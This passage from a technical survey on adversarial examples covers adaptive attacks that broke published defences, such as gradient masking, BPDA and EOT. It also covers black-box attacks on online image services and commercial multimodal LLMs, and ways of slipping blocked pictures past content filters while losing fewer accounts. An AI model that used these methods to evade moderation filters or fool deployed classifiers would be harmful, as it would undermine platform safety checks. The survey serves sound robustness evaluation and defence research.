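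Two pictures can also be close in Lp distance and look different. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed people pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures that were closer together than the commonly used limits. Participants frequently thought the two pictures showed different digits or objects. A small Lp distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

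Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but an ℓ2 limit either allows both changes or excludes both.

A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding one may be as hard as the original task. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could build a perfect classifier by comparing each new picture with labelled ones. Gilmer and colleagues add that some of the best existing similarity measures use neural networks, which are what the measures are supposed to test.

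### Digits that change inside the ball

If a small change within the ball can turn one digit into another, a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere inside it. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for images where such a change alters the true digit but not the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

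Their simplest example is a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Since most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, this undoes almost any change smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.45 that turn a one into a four. People can see the strokes, but the classifier turns them black and still labels the image "one".

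Tramèr and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the experiment in 2020. Their program starts with a test digit and searches the training set for an example of a different digit that is close to it after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For an ℓ∞ budget, it then moves each pixel towards the other digit by at most ε. For an ℓ0 budget, it copies only the groups of pixels that matter to the digit's identity. The team also made 50 pictures by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

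To find out whether the digits had really changed, they asked 40 people to label 100 pictures each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. None of the unaltered pictures reached that threshold. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| ℓ∞ budget | Digit changed, by program | Digit changed, by hand |
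|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. A one-pixel-wide line across the whole picture changes about as many pixels and leaves the digit intact. The automated figures at 0.3 and for ℓ0 are somewhat uncertain because Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier paper gives both 14% and 21% for the first, and both 48% and 55% for the second, possibly because only one count required a 70% majority.

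Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the program had made at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%. Always repeating the original label would have given almost the same agreement, since people had switched to a new digit on 37% and 88% of the pictures, respectively. The proof is correct, since it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same.

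At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of the pictures whose digit had changed, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained for that budget, did so on none. This comparison uses only about 21 pictures, and in the 2019 version of the experiment the ordinary network also scored 0%. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network gave the same label as people.

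Such a network can still do well on the normal test set because MNIST contains cues that are too robust. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an eight in this collection, although it is of little use for recognizing eights in general. Changing pixels by up to 0.4 hardly affects this count, because most start near 0 or 1. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite problem, useful patterns that are too easy to change. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

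### Is robustness in a small ball still necessary?

Rando and colleagues defend the standard benchmark by arguing that robustness within the ball is necessary, though not sufficient, for general robustness. The background and line attacks are consistent with this, since they show only that it isn't sufficient. The label-changing digits cast doubt on the claim that robustness within the ball is necessary.

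Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular picture into one of another class. If ε is below ε*, every picture in the ball has the same correct label, so a classifier must be robust there to label them all correctly. If ε is above ε*, the ball also contains a picture of another class, so a robust classifier, which keeps its answer throughout the ball, must mislabel at least one picture.

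On MNIST, the usual budget is above ε* for a considerable share of digits. At a budget of 0.3, people's labels changed for 26% of the handmade pictures. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most about 74% on those digits, yet Gowal and colleagues certified 92% on the full test set. At 0.4, the limit would be about 12%, compared with a certified 87%. These limits are rough because they come from only 50 handmade pictures, but the gaps are too large for the small sample to explain, so a higher certified accuracy at these budgets can mean a worse classifier.

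The argument that robustness is necessary still holds at smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues object that even networks trained with ε below 0.1 were fooled more easily than an ordinary network by digits altered enough to change their true label. But those digits had changed by 0.3 or more, well outside the range used in training. The result shows a side effect of current training methods, not a contradiction in requiring robustness at 0.1. A classifier could keep its answer within 0.1 and still recognise a new digit at 0.3.

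For natural images, the budget at which this conflict becomes serious is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that defences trained on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 already exceed that budget, and they cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images show that the conflict affects some of the test set even at 8/255. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

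## Published defences broken by attackers who knew them

Most defences for image classifiers come without a certificate. Their designers instead report a robust accuracy that they measured themselves, which means little if the attacks they used were built for other models. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows how the completed defence works. Between 2016 and 2020, a few researchers used adaptive attacks to re-test more than thirty published defences and detectors, nearly all of which did worse than their designers had reported.

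### Defensive distillation

Papernot and his co-workers proposed defensive distillation, a training method that changes how a network turns its class scores z into probabilities. The usual formula, called softmax, gains a "temperature" T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

In defensive distillation, the designer trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its output probabilities for each training picture. A second network of the same shape learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1 in use. In the original tests, this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

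The protection came from a rounding error. Because training divides the scores by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute scores for a picture added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, scores this large make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, the same failure that Croce and Hein's DLR loss later avoided. In a short paper from the same summer, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had modified an existing attack by shrinking the scores again and making two other small changes. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

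Their longer paper introduced what researchers now call the Carlini and Wagner attack. For a target class t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( z_other − z_t, −κ ).

Here z_other is the highest score among the classes other than t. Suppose a distilled network gives the true class a score of 1,000 and the target 600. The probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0, but the difference of 400 still has a slope, so the program can reduce it. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's score reaches z_other, and from then on the program only makes the change smaller. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The program finds a suitable c by repeated halving, much as Szegedy and colleagues found theirs. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, it writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w.

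This attack succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change it needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a benefit Carlini and Wagner call marginal. Although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, it is still only about a third of the ℓ2 size of an eight-level change to every value. Shrinking the scores did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

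### Detectors

Other researchers tried to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. All ten failed when the attacker used a loss function written for the particular detector.

A detector from 2019 shows how this can happen. It adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores change more than they normally would. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that it was catching the habits of particular attacks. PGD pushes the wrong class to an unusually high score. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary,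 where a little noise is enough to change the label. They therefore took an unaltered picture x_t from another class and searched for a change that gave the attacked picture the same scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂².

The detector now caught 17% of the attacks. When the search also averaged over the noise, the classifier was wrong every time and the detector caught none of the attacks, so it flagged normal pictures more often than attacks.

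Combining detectors did not help much either. The 2017 paper *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* found combinations that were not significantly harder to beat than their components.

### Gradient masking and how to get round it

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples nearby but lacks the gradients an attack would use to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

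Against distillation, a changed loss was enough. That does not work if the defence contains a step with no useful slope at all. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a slightly larger value also becomes 0.4, so the slope is zero. The attacker can run the defence as it is to get the prediction, then pretend while computing the gradient that the rounding step passes its input through unchanged:

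slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x),

where g is the rounding step and f the classifier. If the loss has a slope of 2 at 0.4, the attacker raises the value in small steps. At 0.46 it rounds to 0.5, and the loss goes up by about 0.2. A change of 0.03 was enough, within the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Any smooth function close to the blocked step can serve as the stand-in. They used it only for the gradient, because replacing the step in the prediction as well worked much less well or not at all.

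Randomness needs a different remedy. If the defence transforms the picture at random, a gradient computed from one draw is right for that draw and may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over n draws at every step:

g = (1/n) Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x), y),

where tᵢ is the i-th random transformation. This is expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

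If a defence runs a long loop before classifying, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can use a stand-in for the whole loop, or search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

### Thermometer encoding, from symptom to corrected number

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds six of the ten thresholds. Its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary gradient descent can't run on such a code, so the designers wrote a special attack and used it for both adversarial training and testing. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

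The designers' own results contained evidence that the defence was weaker than it appeared. When they computed adversarial examples on a different network and tested them on their own, accuracy fell to 67%, lower than under attacks that used all the model's parameters. The higher accuracy under those attacks can't reflect real robustness, because an attacker with the parameters could also have submitted the images computed on the other network.

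Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the jumps in the code. A digit changes from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else. For the gradient only, they replaced the k-th of l digits with

min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 ),

which rises steadily once x passes the threshold. They first reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack, which ruled out a difference between the models. With the stand-in, accuracy fell to 30%.

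In the same study, adversarial training without thermometer encoding gave 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding had made the network worse, probably because the network had trained against the weak attack and learned to resist only that. For thermometer encoding without adversarial training, the designers had claimed 50%, and the corrected figure was 0%.

### Warning signs

The 67% is an example of hardness inversion, a result in which a stronger attacker seems to do worse than a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, most of them inversions:

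- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling inside the norm ball finds errors that a gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.

The last sign appeared in a 2019 defence that combines many networks through an error-correcting code. It kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can beat the 10% expected from guessing. The designers had seen accuracy fall as the budget grew and took this as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found an unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms in the defence. At a budget of 0.031, where the published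 accuracy was 57%, removing the chain and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attacks on each wrong class brought it below 5%.

Some researchers began to treat the five signs as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that the signs miss some kinds of masking, particularly in networks with injected noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases. An inversion proves that an attack was too weak, but an attack can be too weak without producing one.

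### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. They got past all thirteen with techniques that were already well known. All but one of the design teams they contacted agreed that the attacks worked.

The table gives results from both re-evaluations. The budgets are in ℓ∞.

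| Defence | Re-tested | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | 2018 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
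| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is the main exception. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, and AutoAttack later did so by only a few points.

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can switch different units on. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They plotted the loss near a test picture and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The slope on one stretch did not predict the next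 jump, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. This reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and hides nothing from the attacker. The original evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture far away and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

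An attack can also have the wrong goal. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but the attack could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. Their attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with 5% of normal pictures rejected. They had expected this defence to hold, and they think 37% is probably close to its true robust accuracy.

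They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still found evaluations with ordinary mistakes such as mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar reliance on fixed attacks in privacy research, where designers had used them to test whether anyone could reconstruct a model's training pictures. Attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more.

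### Defences that change at test time

The standard game assumes a fixed classifier, but some defences behave differently each time they run. They may transform the picture at random, clean it with a generative model (purification), or adjust the classifier to the picture it has just received. The procedure itself stays fixed. Athalye and colleagues give the attacker the network, the code and the probability distribution of any random choices, but not the choices themselves.

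Against a randomised defence, an altered picture that fools the classifier on 90% of draws will fool it ten times out of ten only about 35% of the time. Athalye and colleagues required ten out of ten when they attacked the random resizing defence, which enlarges a picture by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size. There are about 12,500 ways to do this, and the designers had called an attack over a large number of them "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample at each step, and even by the ten-out-of-ten standard they got the classifier to give the attacker's chosen label for every picture.

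Randomness can also help an attacker who only resubmits the same input. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that sampled internal values at random and misclassified the same unaltered digit on 5% to 10% of attempts. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submitted one digit 14 times would have about an even chance of at least one error.

Mixup inference blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the classifier's predictions. Its designers tested it by averaging several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had already failed. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without Mixup, so the defence added almost no robustness.

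ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, did somewhat better. Without adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 35% to 15% when the attack combined a stand-in with averaging. Even when Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the network alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the network itself slightly robust.

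Purifiers combine randomness with long loops. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but an attack using a stand-in for the purifier reduced accuracy to 9%. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and remove it step by step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) names the same two obstacles to testing them. Even accuracy on unattacked pictures varies from run to run. For one earlier purifier, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reports 86.9%, plus or minus 0.44 points.

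*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses a deterministic purifier, so an attacker does not have to average over random draws. Under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, the purifier raised the robust accuracy of one ImageNet classifier from 16.6% to 34.1%.

Recent defences for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, also come with adaptive attacks by their own designers. The attacker in *ATAC* (2025) knows every component and averages over the whole procedure. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) uses a detector that responds to suspicious pictures, and the attack tries to maximise

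classification loss − β·max( p(x) − τ, 0 ),

where p is the detector's response, τ its threshold and β the weight on avoiding detection. With β = 0, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6%. It fell to 27.2% with β = 0.1 and rose again to 34.7% with β = 1, because the attack then spent too much of its budget on the detector. The defence clearly does something against this attack, since accuracy without it was 0.3% at β = 0.1. But a value of β that nobody tried might give less than 27.2%, and these figures have the same weakness as those in the 2020 papers: the people who built the defence also built the attack.

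### Who should move last

In all these re-evaluations, the defender commits to a design and the attacker then adapts to it. The usual argument for this order comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Details of a design tend to leak, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. A classifier that is safe only while attackers don't know its defence has the same problem. Athalye and colleagues add that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

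Carlini writes in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* that the AES cipher was "basically perfect" within six years, while undergraduates were still breaking new defences against adversarial examples after a longer period. Part of the reason may be that these defences have nothing that works like a key. A randomised defence can keep its random draw secret, but one altered picture can succeed on nearly all draws, whereas a wrong guess at an AES key reveals nothing useful.

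The ten detectors show that the order in which attacker and defender move can decide the result. Some caught attacks designed without regard to the detector, since such attacks produce the fixed distribution of inputs that Gilmer and colleagues describe. All ten failed once the attacker could respond. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of claims and refutations.

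Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that the adaptive standard is too demanding of defenders and too lenient on attackers, because it tests a model in isolation against an attacker who already has complete access. An operator can also restrict access, watch for unusual queries and react before the attack is ready. Yet all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either filter inputs or retrain the model. They also say that reviewers reject any defence that might fail against some future attack, and that this discourages work on partial protection.

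One published attack targets a hospital system that flags improper access to patient records. It assumes the attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detector's parameters. Even in the partial-knowledge version, the attacker must know roughly 24,700 of the approximately 82,500 record accesses in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would witness about 140 in that time.

This is a strong objection to treating every white-box result as a practical threat, but a much weaker defence of the broken methods. Distillation and thermometer encoding did not detect attackers or slow them down, and their designers had claimed that they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Being able to respond also helps only if the operator notices the attack, and attackers can then target the replacement model. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how long an attack takes to prepare or how long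 it keeps working, and a test of a response such as Lowd and Meek's frequent retraining has to measure both. Athalye and colleagues deliberately exclude preparation time because, in their view, a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

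## Online image services: attacking through queries

The researchers who broke those defences had a copy of each network on their own computers. A company that sells image recognition over the internet keeps its network on its servers. A customer sends a picture and gets back a label, sometimes with a score. An attacker has to learn about the network from these answers, and the company can count, limit and charge for queries.

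### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers on the servers of MetaMind, Amazon and Google using only the labels that came back. They trained a substitute, a local model that imitates the service's answers, and ran an ordinary white-box attack on it. The substitute is a surrogate whose training labels come from the target itself:

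1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the service to label them, and train the substitute on the answers.
3. Make a new picture from each old one, x + λ · sign(J(x)), where J(x) holds the slopes of the substitute's output for the label that the service gave.
4. Ask the service to label the new pictures, retrain on the whole collection, and return to step 3.

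The new pictures lie in directions where the substitute's output is changing, so their labels help show where the service switches from one class to another. Pictures of random noise did not work, probably because they look nothing like digits. The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

For the MetaMind test, the team uploaded MNIST's training digits and let the service train a network, which reached 94.97% clean accuracy. A substitute that started from 150 test digits was only 81.20% accurate, but when the team used it to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered with it. A substitute can classify poorly and still help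 an attacker if its decision boundaries lie roughly where the service's do. By the doubling rule, the two attacks took about 9,600 and 6,400 queries.

Attacks on Amazon's and Google's models needed fewer queries. After 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute produced images of digits that Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. A six-round attack needed 2,000 queries instead of 6,400 when it extended only a random sample of the images in later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the step. The misclassification rates were then 95.83% for Amazon and 97.72% for Google.

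These were easy targets because Papernot and colleagues had trained all three models through their own accounts, on a public collection of digits, and Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression. The budget of 0.3 is also large.

The substitute also worked against a network with masked gradients. In a local test, the team trained a network on single-step adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples made with the network's own gradients fooled it on 10.12% of digits, while examples made with the substitute's gradients fooled it on 38.54%. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern, in which a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, as a warning sign of masked gradients.

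### Why one change fools several models

A linear example shows how an attack on the substitute can also work on the service. Suppose the substitute's score has weights of 3, −2 and 0.5, the service's has weights of 2, −1 and −0.5, and the attacker may change each input value by up to 0.1. To lower the substitute's score as much as possible, the attacker changes the values by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. This lowers the substitute's score by 0.55 and the service's by 0.25. An attacker who knew the service's weights could have lowered its score by 0.35, so the attack computed on the substitute achieves about 70% of the possible effect, even though the third weight has opposite signs in the two models.

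Real models agree similarly. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with those of the targets, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes transfer both within and between kinds of model. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the agreement to shared data and training methods. Well-trained models of natural images develop similar internal features because they learn from similar pictures. Most also train on randomly cropped and resized copies, which teaches them to recognise objects at different sizes. This explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, since networks that learn from similar photographs can come to rely on the same faint patterns.

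Transfer is harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The surrogate soon assigns that label a probability close to 1, and from then on the attack mostly exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models lack. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale the picture at random at every step, so that only changes that still work after rescaling are useful. Attacking several surrogates at once has a similar effect.

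### Transfer to current services

In the 2016 experiment, the attacker supplied the training data for Google's model, because the Prediction API trained on each customer's own data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service for labeling everyday pictures that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The attacker did not know the model's architecture or training set.

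Liu and colleagues later tested transfer to the same service and two others. They altered 100 photographs towards each of five labels, such as "goose" and "parachute", with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the labels the service returned included the target or a near equivalent.

| Service | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 55.0% | 86.0% |
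| Microsoft Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% |

The attack needed no queries to the service, and Liu and colleagues chose its settings without feedback from the targets. However, some of the labels accepted as equivalent were broad, such as "sign" for "street sign" and "snout" for "hippopotamus". *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found Google Cloud Vision much harder to transfer to than the research models in earlier studies, and Google's service was also the most resistant one here. Untargeted attacks have an easier goal. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested several published attacks on four Chinese labelling services, whose average accuracy fell from 60% on clean pictures to between 23% and 36%.

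Current services often describe a picture in sentences. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered each of 1,000 pictures, again within a budget of 16/255, so that five freely available image models would represent it similarly to a chosen target picture. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered picture and the target, and counted the attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at least 0.5 out of 1. In August 2026 the attack succeeded on 61.4% of pictures against GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

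Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. With a threshold of 0.9, a different attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on slightly older commercial models. Jia and colleagues also chose their settings by measuring success on six commercial models, so they did use feedback from services, though not from the August models. The perturbation size, 16/255, is the one at which the earlier bobsled photograph visibly changed. In Liu and colleagues' pictures, a bird's crest came to look like church windows, so some of these attacks may work by drawing a faint version of the target.

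Even with these reservations, keeping the parameters secret protects a service less than the 2016 experiments on digits might suggest. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey similarly found that attackers who knew nothing of the target's parameters did nearly as well as white-box attackers if they knew enough about its training data or training process. Simple filtering doesn't remove the problem either. On a sample of 100 pictures per model, Jia and colleagues' average success rate was 85.5% without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after the most effective of six clean-up methods.

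### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can't rely on transfer can measure the target itself. Suppose a service gives a picture a score of 0.700 for "weapon". The attacker adds a faint random pattern and the score is 0.694. Subtracting the same pattern gives 0.706. The pattern lowers the score, so the next version of the picture should contain some of it. Averaging over n patterns uₖ gives an estimate of the gradient:

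g ≈ (1/n) Σ [ s(x + huₖ) − s(x − huₖ) ] / (2h) · uₖ,

where s is the score and h a small step. Measuring the slope of every input value separately would take two queries per value, or 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour picture. Fifty random patterns take 100 queries and give a much rougher estimate, which is often good enough for one step. A hundred such steps would take 10,000 queries. AutoAttack's Square Attack is also score-based.

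### Following the boundary with labels

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the picture usually doesn't change that label, but the attacker can still find the point where it changes. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the plan that most of these attacks share.

The attacker starts with the original picture, which the service blocks, and another that it accepts, and submits an equal blend of the two. If the service blocks the blend, the boundary lies between the blend and the accepted picture. Otherwise, it lies between the blend and the original. Ten such halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two starting pictures. The attacker then slightly varies the direction from the original, keeps directions in which the boundary is closer, and repeats until the accepted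 picture looks almost like the blocked one. Lowd and Meek's spammer also located a threshold by halving, but a neural network's boundary is curved, so the attacker has to keep measuring it.

Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. OPT measures the full distance to the boundary in many random directions. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use one query per direction to find only whether the boundary is closer or farther. RayS, designed for ℓ∞, flips the sign of the change over a rectangle of pixels and keeps the flip if it brings the boundary closer.

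The original label-based attack, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks need far fewer. All of them assume that the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed between queries, so retraining the classifier during the attack would make earlier measurements unreliable.

### Some queries cost more than others

Researchers have usually counted the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues object that a filter for nudity or malware does not treat all queries alike. An accepted holiday photograph costs the sender almost nothing, while a blocked picture can lead to a suspended account. They propose the cost

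cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter blocks, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one.

Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries, the filter flags half of them, and the platform bans an account after ten flags. The attacker uses up 5,000/10 = 500 accounts to alter one picture. The queries might cost little, but getting 500 accounts takes money and effort, and opening them could attract attention.

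The example resembles a measured case. Debenedetti and colleagues ran the main label-based attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries per picture needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. On a 224 × 224 picture, an ℓ2 distance of 10 is equivalent to changing every color value by about 6.6 levels. The last column applies the ten-flag rule.

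| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 153 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 179 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 25 |

An attacker who knows about the penalty can search in a way that triggers fewer flags. Halving the interval triggers a flag on about half of the queries. Moving from the accepted picture towards the original in small steps triggers only one flag, when the search crosses the boundary. With 1,000 possible positions, however, the small steps could take up to 1,000 queries instead of ten. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag and then small steps within the last interval, which triggers two flags and takes at most about 63 queries.

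With small steps throughout, OPT needed 686 flagged queries instead of 4,975, or 69 accounts instead of 498. But its accepted queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million per picture. Under the cost formula, this lowers the total cost only if a flag costs at least about 390 times as much as an ordinary query. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these attacks for treating accepted queries as nearly free, and proposes attacks that limit the combined cost.

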